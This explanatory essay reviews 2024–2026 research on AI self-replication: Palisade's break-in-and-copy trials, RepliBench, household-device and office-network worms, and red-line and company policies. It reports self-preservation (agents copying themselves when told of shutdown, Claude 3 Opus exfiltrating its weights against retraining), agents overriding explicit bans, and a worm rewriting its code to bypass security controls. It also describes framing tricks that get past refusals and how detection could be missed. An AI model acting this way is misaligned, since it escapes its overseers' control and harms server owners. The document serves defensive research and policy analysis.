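The team's next study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025), came closer to that. The agent now had to install its copy in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, though on the same physical server. The team tested 32 models ten times each. Eleven succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded seven times each. One of the eleven succeeded three times with only 14 billion parameters,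 few enough to run on a good personal computer. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark generally succeeded more often, with a correlation of about 0.69.

The researchers deliberately left some items off the list of software the agent needed, so it had to find out what was missing. But they supplied the login for the new container in the task, and the agent's own folder held the scripts that start its model. The trials show that fairly ordinary models of 2024 could move their own software and get it running again, but not whether they could have found a machine or gained access to one.

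### RepliBench and AISI's trend figures

RepliBench, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2025, splits self-copying into separate skills, including paying for computers and keeping access to them. It tests these skills in 20 evaluations with 86 tasks in total, using simulated cloud companies and payment services instead of real ones where possible.

The best of the seven models that AISI first tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of independent attempts would score about 52%. An agent that had to complete several such steps in a row would need to be far more reliable than a model needs to be to score 50%.

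The models were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a server of the right size or sending a cryptocurrency payment. They failed completely at a simple know-your-customer check, in which a provider verifies a customer's identity, and they struggled to set up agents that would keep running.

The rise from 5% to 60% that Air and colleagues cite comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The figures are the best scores on only 11 of the 20 evaluations. Two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but still had trouble deploying copies and keeping access to the machines. The Fudan team had found that much weaker models could deploy copies, but RepliBench requires more than producing one working copy in a prepared container. One of its tasks, for example, requires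 an agent to spread copies across a network of machines and checks whether a copy can do the same.

AISI does not appear to have published newer RepliBench results than those from the third quarter of 2025, so the trend does not cover the models involved in the 2026 incidents.

### Palisade's combined test

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research combined a break-in with a full copy in one experiment. They put an agent in one container and a web application with a planted security flaw in another, and connected the two through an isolated network. A single prompt told the agent to take control of the target and install a working model and harness there. The harness approved every command automatically, and nobody helped the agent.

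The researchers tracked eight milestones. To break in, the agent had to find the web application, obtain a login, use it to enter the target and gain full administrator control. It then had to find the model's files on its own machine, transfer them, start an inference server and get an answer from the copy. Only a copy that answered requests counted as a success.

The headline rates leave out refusals, which the last column below includes.

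| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
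| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Across all the study's runs, Qwen3.6-27B succeeds nearly twice as often as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the two models' success rates match when refusals are excluded. For an open-weight model, the rate excluding refusals is the better guide to what a criminal could achieve, since further training can remove the refusals. A customer of a closed model can't retrain it so freely and has to word the request so that the model doesn't refuse.

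Getting past a model's refusals may not be hard. Air and colleagues found that describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test could get past Qwen's. The refusals were also erratic. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third, and the researchers attribute the last figure to the target's name. Opus 4.6, the most successful model, refused in only four of 40 runs.

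The closed Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves, so their figures measure something slightly different from self-replication. Opus 4.6's 81% is the rate at which it broke in and set up Qwen. The new agent would then run on Qwen, so its success rate would be Qwen's 19%. In the companies' own earlier tests, models also installed a small openly available model instead of themselves. Air and colleagues use the closed models mainly to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up.

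Most of the differences between models appeared after the break-in. Opus 4 gained administrator control of the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only eight and produced two working copies. GPT-5.1 took control in 77 of the 85 runs in which it did not refuse, but none ended with a working copy. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and left a working copy in 29. Claude could already exploit the planted flaw in May 2025, and by February 2026 it had improved at moving very large files and configuring a model server.

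A model's ability to copy itself is hard to suppress because it depends on skills that companies want agents to have, such as transferring files and configuring servers. A developer could hardly train a model to be bad at these tasks without making it worse at its legitimate work.

With a few dozen runs per model, some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Qwen3.6-35B produced four copies in 31 runs and its predecessor of the same size produced none in 25, a difference that could easily occur between two equally able models. The rise from two to 29 successes in 36 runs between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 is too large to be due to chance.

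### From one copy to the next

A copy that makes more copies is harder to deal with than a single copy. To test whether replicas could copy themselves again, Air and colleagues saved the state of each machine on which an agent had installed a working replica, then used that state as the starting point for an attack on a new target with a different flaw.

| Round, with Qwen3.5-122B | Gained administrator control | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
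|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Its copies | 107 of 114 | 10 of 114 | 9% | 9% |
| Copies of those copies | 90 of 94 | 6 of 94 | 6% | 1% |

The copies broke in more often than the original had, so there is little sign that they had become less capable. A complete copy of a weights file contains the same numbers as the original. In the later rounds, the problems came after the break-in, when the first agent was supposed to hand over to a second agent that would do the copying. In the last round, only 29 of the 90 agents that had taken control started this second agent. Runs that got further usually failed because a transfer timed out or because the agent ran out of context, the amount of text a model can process at once.

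If the three success rates were independent, about one attempt in 930 would get through all three rounds in a row, even without refusals. A real agent could do better, since it could try again or choose another target. But the number of copies grows only if each one produces, on average, more than one further copy before somebody stops it. At 6% to 9% per attempt, a copy would need between 11 and 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. Air and colleagues offer a simulator of such growth, and its results depend on the success rates and number of targets that the user assumes.

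The researchers also ran a chain without saved machines or restarts. They rented four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on the Canadian machine. The agent broke into the American server, copied its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the new copy, which did the same to the Finnish server. The third copy was running in India 2 hours and 41 minutes after the start, an average of roughly 54 minutes per copy. The researchers stopped the experiment at that point, although the last copy could have gone on.

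The chain shows that a fairly small model can spread between real servers on three continents without help. The study gives no success rate for this set-up, but at the model's 33% success rate against the first target, three successes in a row would occur about 4% of the time. The researchers had also configured each server so that the same name always led to the next target, so the agents didn't have to look for one.

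### Signs on the servers

An agent that copies itself this way leaves traces that the owner of either machine could notice. Air and colleagues list large transfers, unusual GPU use, new inference servers and network scanning, in which one machine probes others for a way in. They also explain why people might miss these signs. The targets had no intrusion detection, so the experiments did not measure how often people would miss them.

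| Sign | What the owner could notice | How it could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | About 119 gigabytes arriving, for the 122-billion-parameter model | Agents used several copying methods, and some downloaded the weights from Hugging Face |
| Inference server | A new program that serves a model | Agents chose different folders, settings and start-up scripts, so no fixed pattern identifies a copy |
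| GPU use | GPUs that become busy when nobody has scheduled work | Heavy GPU use is normal where people work on machine learning |
| Scanning | One machine contacting many others | An agent that already knows its target needs very little of it |

Because models can copy themselves with different tools, a rule that looks for a particular program can miss a transfer. Limiting the amount of data moved avoids this problem, since a network monitor can detect 119 gigabytes moving between two servers whichever tool is used. But the limit has to be low enough to catch the 27-billion-parameter model, which can be as small as 13.5 gigabytes, a size within the range of ordinary backups and datasets.

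A download from Hugging Face is harder to interpret. Nobody told the agents that they could get the weights there, but some, most often those running on Opus 4.6, worked out that the model was public and downloaded it. In these cases, the second machine connects to a site that many machine-learning teams use every day.

The inference server seems to be the best sign to act on, because a copy can't run without one. An organisation could list its approved model servers and treat any other as suspect, regardless of its settings or how its weights arrived. This takes more discipline than many research groups have, and the list wouldn't reveal an agent that copies only its instructions and calls a hosted model.

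Scanning would probably be easier to notice outside the laboratory than in these experiments. An agent that wasn't given a target would have to probe many machines to find one with both a suitable GPU and a security flaw it could exploit. Defenders already watch for such probing because human intruders do it too.

The speed of copying is the strongest argument for pessimism. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. The comparison is inexact because the median covers many kinds of intrusion, and many human intruders take care to avoid detection. An agent that fills two GPUs and transfers 119 gigabytes should be easier to spot than an intruder reading email. Still, detection would have to be many times faster than usual to stop the first copy from making another.

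AISI's experience in July 2026 suggests that an organisation that knows what its normal traffic looks like can detect agents through unusual traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the security team noticed odd data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. The agents were attacking outside targets and are not known to have copied themselves. The test had begun on 25 July, so some of their activity may have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

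### How much the easy targets matter

Palisade's targets were much easier to break into than a well-run company's servers. Each had one simple flaw, which the researchers chose, and lacked the usual protections, such as a firewall for web traffic, limits on repeated requests and software that detects intruders. Each application also exposed a login for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do. An intruder would normally need several more steps to get from the application to the operating system.

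The prompts also helped. They named the target and told the agent not to stop until it had finished. The prompts for the closed models also mentioned that the target had GPUs and internet access, and those for the open-weight models told the agent to hand over to a second agent so that the first would not run out of context. But the researchers did not train any model for the task or tailor the harness to it, and someone who did both could expect better results.

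Air and colleagues acknowledge these limits and regard the copying, not the break-in, as their main contribution. The study is convincing evidence that an agent with a way into a suitable machine can often copy itself there. It provides very little evidence about how many machines on the internet an agent could get into.

Events since May have weakened the objection that real defences would stop such agents. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers within hours, but hundreds of them worked together and their models stayed on OpenAI's hardware. The agents in Palisade's experiments brought a complete model with them but faced no defences. A rogue agent outside its developer's control would have to get past defences while bringing its model with it, and then find GPUs it could use without the owner noticing.

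### Copying without an instruction

All the results so far come from agents that researchers told to copy a model. Whether an agent would copy a model unprompted is a separate question, and depends heavily on what counts as a prompt.

AISI reports no evidence of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* claims more broadly that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The finding on replication is hard to judge because AISI doesn't say how many transcripts it searched for self-replication, though it describes searching more than 2,700 for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Even finding no attempts in that many transcripts would be consistent with models attempting to self-replicate in one run out of 900.

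Other researchers have seen models copy themselves without an explicit order, usually after giving them a strong reason. In one trial, Pan and colleagues told a Qwen agent to read a notice about a system upgrade and keep the system and its processes running. According to the notice, the old version, which was the agent itself, would be permanently shut down. The agent then copied itself to another machine. Nobody had told it to do so, but the notice gave the risk of self-replication as the reason for the shutdown, so the agent had already read about the idea when it tried to keep the system running. The researchers present this as a single successful case, so it can't be used to estimate how often models do this.

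Air and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The difference suggests that the threat of retraining, rather than a general tendency to spread, produced most of the behaviour.

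*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models under more ordinary pressure. The models ran as agents on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that can start or stop instances of a program as demand changes. The paper reported that more than half showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

In their first scenario, an agent handled incoming requests and had to bring its workload back to a healthy level. The instructions didn't mention copying, but the normal way to reduce the load on such a cluster is to start more instances of the overloaded program, which here was the agent. The researchers therefore counted how often an agent started more instances than it needed. Claude Sonnet 4 started 20 instances over ten trials, two each time, and never exceeded the requirement. Qwen2.5-72B started 66 instances and exceeded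 the requirement every time.

In the second scenario, the agent had to keep its service available even though an automated process might shut down instances to save resources. Claude Sonnet 4 now exceeded the requirement in 90% of trials. The researchers interpret this as aggressive copying under a threat to survival, but the agent was following an order to keep the service available, and a human administrator with the same order might also start several spare instances.

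The copies also did not leave the cluster, where the agents had permission to manage the machines. The closed models' weights were never on the cluster, so their "copies" were more instances of the agent program calling the same hosted model. Too many of these instances can waste a lot of computing power, but they are easy to shut down.

In a more informative variation, the researchers forbade the agent to use any cluster resources. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in nine of ten trials without the ban and in two with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself entirely. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their results show that Claude Sonnet 4 still started new instances in all ten trials. Qwen3-32B did so in nine. The ban conflicted with the order to fix the overload, and these agents followed the order rather than the ban.

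The researchers then added a warning that the agent would be shut down if it failed. O4-mini copied itself in three of ten trials instead of two, and the two Claude models and Qwen copied themselves as often as before. The researchers describe o4-mini's result as a sign that self-preservation can override constraints, but a difference of one trial is too small to show that.

AISI's "spontaneous" and Zhang's "uncontrolled" thus describe different events, and both findings can be correct. AISI defines self-replication as a model creating copies without an explicit prompt to do so. Read literally, this definition would include an agent that starts more instances of itself to fix an overload, although the public concern is about agents leaving their owners' systems for reasons of their own. The experiments give good evidence that agents will copy themselves when this helps with an assigned task,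 but almost none that agents seek copies for their own sake.

AISI's newer work shows how far agents will go to complete a task, but it does not test whether they copy themselves. The government's statement about harmful behaviour is already out of date, because AISI's agents carried out attacks in July to solve a hacking challenge. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's newest model attacked targets outside its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such actions, and another model simulated the whole environment, so nothing real was at risk.

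These agents broke rules to finish a task, so a useful test of propensity would give an agent a task that is easier with an extra copy of itself, clearly forbid it from making one, and leave it an honest way to finish without one. The ban in Zhang's study came close, but the overloaded agents had no obvious way to obey both instructions.

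## Experiments with AI that spreads across household devices and office networks

The copies in the experiments by Air and colleagues needed data-centre GPUs, which few machines on the open internet have. In two other 2026 studies, researchers tested whether AI could spread through more common machines. Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, used household devices. A team from the University of Toronto, Cambridge and two other institutions built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help, and released it on a simulated office network.

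### From finding a device to running a model on it

To spread this way, an AI system has to find a device, gain the ability to run commands on it, set up inference so that a model on the device can answer requests, and start looking for the next device from there. For decades, ordinary worms have done all of this except set up inference. But they carry a finished program, which runs only on the kinds of device its author prepared for.

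Household devices differ widely in processor, memory and operating system, so no single set-up script works on all of them. Zhou and Freeman tested a model with 9 billion parameters on nine types of hardware, and it managed to set up inference on eight. This is good evidence that a small model can adapt to an unfamiliar device once it has access.

Small models do much worse on the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

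Notes from earlier copies can improve a model's success rate. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate of one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation as each generation read its predecessors' notes. The weights stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from the notes. Such gains compound over several stages. If a model's chance of completing each of the four stages rose from 45% to 84%, its chance of completing all four would rise from about 4% to about 50%.

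### How fifteen television boxes can run one model

A language model consists of layers, blocks of weights that each transform a list of numbers and pass on the result. The layers always run in the same order, so they can be on different machines. One device can run the first few layers and send the resulting numbers to another device, which runs the next few. The last device produces a token, which is a word or part of a word, and the process repeats for the next token.

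The Anthropic researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and split Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters, across them. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), each box held two layers. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 13 gigabytes, or less than 0.9 gigabytes per box. The researchers linked the boxes themselves, so the test shows that such boxes can run the model but not that an agent could take them over and organise them.

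The chain produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day. An agent could easily use that many to get one new device working, since it has to write commands, interpret the results and correct its mistakes. The Geek's *ИИ-черви становятся реальностью* reports Anthropic's estimate that a single new infection might take more than a day. Adding boxes would make room for a larger model but wouldn't speed this one up, because every token has to pass through all the layers in order.

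A chain of household devices is also fragile, because if somebody unplugs one box, the model loses that box's layers and stops until another box takes over. If each box were available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be available at once only 46% of the time. A replicator could store each layer on several boxes, but it would have to capture more boxes to do so.

Many household devices can be hijacked. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), infected more than two million devices, mostly Android television boxes.

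### The test on eight emulated devices

Zhou and Freeman tested the full sequence on eight emulated (software-simulated) Android devices on a network closed off by a firewall. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight in four of five trials. With only five trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 38% to 96%. No other open-weight model they tested completed the sequence. They add that models stronger than GLM-5.2 can also do it, presumably meaning closed models.

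GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on a television box. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the study at length, says that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device. The model directing the spread was therefore not copying itself, and switching off its server would have stopped the spread. The closed models in Palisade's tests also installed a model other than themselves.

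The researchers also made breaking in trivial, since every device had a connection for software developers that accepted commands without a password. They call the results an upper bound on real-world success. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The smaller open-weight models failed to complete even this simplified version.

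Saxton's own experiment illustrates how unreliable the smallest models are. He put a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls the lights in his house and gave it a list of three devices it could use. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

La Nouvelle Tribune quotes the researchers as saying that, for now, the floor and the ceiling do not cross, which presumably means that the smallest model that can complete the sequence is still too large to run on such devices. Zhou and Freeman expect this minimum size to fall. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after.

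The forecast concerns only performance on the simplified tests, so it is a narrower claim than some headlines suggest. A small model that passed them in December would have shown that it can spread among devices that give it access. Many real devices come close to this, which is why Anthropic wants manufacturers to stop shipping default passwords, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic sugiere que la IA podrá autorreplicarse pronto sin centros de datos* (2026). To spread to other devices, the model would have to find and use a real flaw, which the forecast does not cover.

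Results from Air and colleagues give some support to the assumed pace. In their tests, Qwen3.6-27B did at least as well as Qwen3.5-122B, which is from the previous version and more than four times as large.

The exact date is much less certain. A model has to complete every stage, so a moderate improvement at each one can take it from almost always failing to often succeeding. Progress on the whole sequence may therefore be sudden, and a forecast based on the trend in average scores could easily be off by several months in either direction.

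Even if the forecast is right, the first such replicators would probably be slow. Zhou and Freeman give a doubling time of days, which Digital Trends shortens to roughly a day. If each infection took a day and each working model needed 15 boxes, a chain that captured one box at a time would take about two weeks to assemble a second chain. To double within days, it would have to run on fewer, more powerful devices or work on several infections at once. Each box is idle while the others process a token, so the chain could use that time to work on other infections.

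### A worm on a simulated office network

The worm described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 preprint by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, can use devices too weak to run its AI model, such as cameras and printers. The model is open-weight and small enough for a single GPU. When the worm captures a machine with a GPU, it installs the model there. On other machines, it installs only the agent software, which sends its queries to a GPU machine elsewhere in the network.

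The researchers released the worm 15 times on a network of 33 virtual machines, which included Linux servers, Windows computers and simulated household and industrial devices. Each run lasted seven days without human involvement. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. It started from one machine, so the number of infected machines doubled about every 38 hours on average. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

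The preprint also says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm identified per run.

| | Zhou and Freeman's emulated test | Guan and colleagues' worm |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 8 emulated Android devices | 33 virtual machines of many kinds |
| Where the directing model ran | On a separate server | At first on GPU machines outside the network, then increasingly on captured ones |
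| What each captured machine received | A small Llama model | The agent software, plus the directing model if there was a GPU |
| How the agent got in | Through a connection without a password | Through common flaws, at least one per machine |
| Spread | All 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials | 20.4 of 33 machines on average |

The Toronto result is the stronger evidence of self-replication, because the model that directs the attack spreads along with it and has to find a different way into each machine. It also complicates Anthropic's account of small models failing when they combine steps. Guan and colleagues had seen the same weaknesses, such as repeating an approach that had already failed, but compensated with an elaborate harness that divides the work into stages, stores findings outside the model and checks that each stage is complete before starting the next. A small model with a specially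 built harness may therefore be much closer to the threshold than its results with a plain one suggest. But a model that fills a data-centre GPU can still be far too large for a television box.

The harness could also look up published security flaws, and the worm exploited three that had become public only after the model's training ended. An ordinary worm can exploit only the flaws its author programmed it to use, so patching those stops it. An organisation facing a worm that can look up new flaws has to patch within days, but many take months.

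The conditions favoured the worm in other ways. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, whereas in a real office the worm would have to find the vulnerable machines among well-protected ones. Nobody responded to the attack, and no security software was running to detect and block it. The researchers were testing whether the agent could adapt to individual machines, not whether it could get past defenders. On the other hand, they deliberately left out features for avoiding detection, which a criminal would want to add.

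In the worm that Guan and colleagues describe, a model running on GPU machines directs the other copies. If defenders shut down every GPU machine running the model, inside and outside the network, the remaining copies would have nothing to direct them. Guan and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that disabling any subset of the captured machines would not neutralise the worm because the others carry on and can recapture cleaned machines. An office usually has few GPU machines and knows where they are, so responders should check those first.

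### Controls that AI companies cannot apply

Refusals, request limits and account bans work only if the attacker sends requests to the company that hosts the model. The worm sends its requests to models on captured machines, so there is no account to close. Guan and colleagues call such central controls "structurally irrelevant". These controls would also fail against a household replicator that ran an open-weight model on captured devices.

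The attacker can train away the model's refusals beforehand. Whoever writes the harness may well use a commercial model to do it, and the company that provides that model could refuse to help, but it has no further part once the worm is running.

Freedom Bunker suspects that Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, published its study to build a case for restricting open-weight models from China. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in such restrictions. But Guan and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, reached the same conclusion about central controls four months earlier with a different experiment.

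### What network operators and device makers could notice

Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly on Palisade's study. He compares sending 100 gigabytes through a company network for each new machine to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. A model divided among television boxes would be much less noticeable, because each box would receive less than a gigabyte, which is less than many of the films it streams.

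The boxes would also exchange very little data, because each one typically passes on a few thousand numbers, or several kilobytes, per token, and the rate is only 0.39 tokens per second. The pattern of this traffic is more unusual, because a television box normally exchanges data with a few video services and has no reason to contact the same boxes in other homes day and night. An internet provider could look for this pattern, or for a box that probes large numbers of addresses, but it would not see traffic between two devices in the same home, which passes only through the household's router.

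The Toronto worm's division of roles makes it flexible but also produces detectable traffic on an office network. A printer or camera that keeps sending requests to a GPU server is suspicious whatever the requests contain. Separating parts of the network would stop such devices from reaching the server, and Guan and colleagues recommend wider use of network isolation to slow worms of this kind.

The researchers also give a reason to rely on signs outside the infected machine. Several times, their agent rewrote its own code to get around security controls on the machine it was attacking. They therefore enforced containment from outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not change it. A network operator has the same advantage over security software on a device that the worm already controls.

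Device makers could watch for a processor that stays busy for days while the device is not in use, or for programs they did not supply. They could also prevent many infections by disabling developer connections before sale and giving each device its own password. But the makers of off-brand boxes have little incentive to do either, and many may offer no updates after the sale. Internet providers are better placed to act on infected boxes because they know which customer uses each connection and can warn that customer or quarantine the line.

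## Self-replication as a red line in international appeals and company rules

Device makers and internet providers can act only once copies have begun to spread. Scientists and campaigners want to step in earlier, by forbidding AI systems to copy themselves without human approval. They call this a red line, a limit that holds whatever the benefit of crossing it. AI companies have mostly used thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic set one for self-replication in 2023. Since then, scientists and campaigners have moved towards calling for an outright ban, while Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped treating self-replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards.

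### From safeguards to prohibition

The idea of a special rule for self-replication goes back at least to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 short statements that about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. It doesn't ban such systems, so a developer could build one as long as it kept the system under control. The word "designed" leaves out systems that can replicate without being designed to, and this gap matters more today than it did in 2017. Nobody designed Qwen or Claude to replicate, but they can copy models because their developers trained them to write software and run servers.

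In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, met in Beijing and went much further. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so an agent that trained a different but equally capable model would also break it. A system that is able to copy itself this way breaks the rule even if it never does so. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented their proposal the next day to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic.

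A year later, a group of researchers including Stuart Russell of Berkeley suggested prohibiting the act of self-replication rather than the capability. Their list of possible rules in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) includes "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves". They class this as a rule about the system's own behaviour, so it applies even when breaking it would help with a user's legitimate request. They offered the list for discussion and did not ask governments to adopt every item.

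The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The call urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but names none. Self-replication appears only in the FAQ, which gives the example of a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers add that they don't endorse any particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so signing the call doesn't commit anyone to a ban on self-replication.

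The differences in wording matter even in a harmless case. In the example from *Personality self-replicators*, Alice told her OpenClaw agent to install a copy of itself at a cloud company, and it did so while she slept.

| Text | What it restricts | Alice's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Building self-replicating systems without strict safeguards | Allowed, with safeguards if the copies could multiply quickly |
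| IDAIS, 2024 | The ability to copy itself without human approval and assistance | Forbidden, because the agent needed no assistance |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | The act of copying itself autonomously | Probably forbidden, although Alice asked for the copy |
| *Global Call* FAQ, example | Developing or deploying systems able to copy themselves without authorisation | The copy is authorised, but the agent could have made it without her order |

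The last row shows the main difficulty with banning a capability. An agent that can copy itself when told to can usually run the same commands without being told. If "system" means the model alone, the ban covers nearly every capable coding model. If it means the model together with its permissions, sandbox and network rules, a developer can comply by ensuring that the agent cannot copy itself without authorisation. The second reading is far more practical, but it sets no limit on the model's own capability, so compliance depends on the controls continuing to work.

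### How Anthropic's threshold disappeared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) sets out how the company intends to manage catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, had a trigger that began with "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", as quoted in a discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. A model that met it would have needed stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, which include strong protection against theft of the model's weights by criminals and other non-state attackers.

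The second version, in October 2024, turned the trigger into a checkpoint. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reaches this checkpoint when it can independently do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The definition no longer requires any copying. Once a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it for more serious abilities and aim to have the ASL-3 security measures in place, or nearly so.

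Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that self-replication "at the levels we initially considered" did not require ASL-3. It was more concerned about a system that could earn its own money and use it to run copies of itself in large operations that would be hard to shut down.

Later experiments partly support this reasoning. Models could produce a working copy of themselves well before they could pay for servers or keep access to them, and a single copy on one machine is not a catastrophe. This supports a higher threshold, but Anthropic described the more dangerous ability without setting a threshold for it.

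*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised the second version of the policy for saying almost nothing about a model removing its own weights from the company. The first version had aimed at containment, which covers both keeping the model in and keeping thieves out, but the second covered only theft. The critic conceded that the difference mattered little at the ASL-3 level.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to withstand. The company argued that the danger from models able to automate research was generally sabotage inside the company, which would not require stealing weights. That may be right about sabotage, but an agent with an employee's permissions is in much the same position as an insider, so a standard that excludes insiders offers less assurance against an agent that copies out its own weights.

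The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. Its table of thresholds has four rows: two on chemical and biological weapons, one on opportunities for high-stakes sabotage and one on automated research. None covers self-replication. The introduction justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one careful developer paused while the rest went on. This explains why Anthropic no longer makes unconditional promises about the overall level of risk, but not why the table includes some dangers and leaves out self-replication.

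Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still has no such row. The closest row now covers "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", meaning systems with broad access to sensitive assets that could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. This row might cover an agent that secretly started copies of itself on Anthropic's servers, but it almost certainly would not cover a customer's agent that installed an open-weight model on a stranger's machine.

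OpenAI made a similar change in the second version of its framework, in 2025. It moved self-replication to a research category, so the company studies the ability without tying fixed safeguards to it. The *Global Call*'s FAQ cites the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as evidence that companies have begun to put behavioural red lines into practice, but Anthropic and OpenAI have moved away from a red line on self-replication.

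### The objection that capability was rising

The companies relaxed their rules while test results were becoming more worrying for safety. Two months after Anthropic dropped its trigger, Pan and colleagues published their first results and called self-replication an early signal of rogue AI. RepliBench scores were also rising. By the time version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which later did best in the tests by Air and colleagues.

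Something similar happened with the threshold for automated research. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to prepare a detailed safety argument once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy's update page on 10 February 2026 that Opus 4.6 did not cross this line, but that it was increasingly difficult to be confident and the decision relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 set the threshold much higher, at a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

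A critic could conclude that Anthropic drops thresholds when its models get close to them. Anthropic could reply that its early thresholds were guesses, which a company should correct once it understands the danger better. The record is consistent with both accounts, but it would support Anthropic's more clearly if the company had replaced the replication threshold with a more demanding one, as it did with the research threshold.

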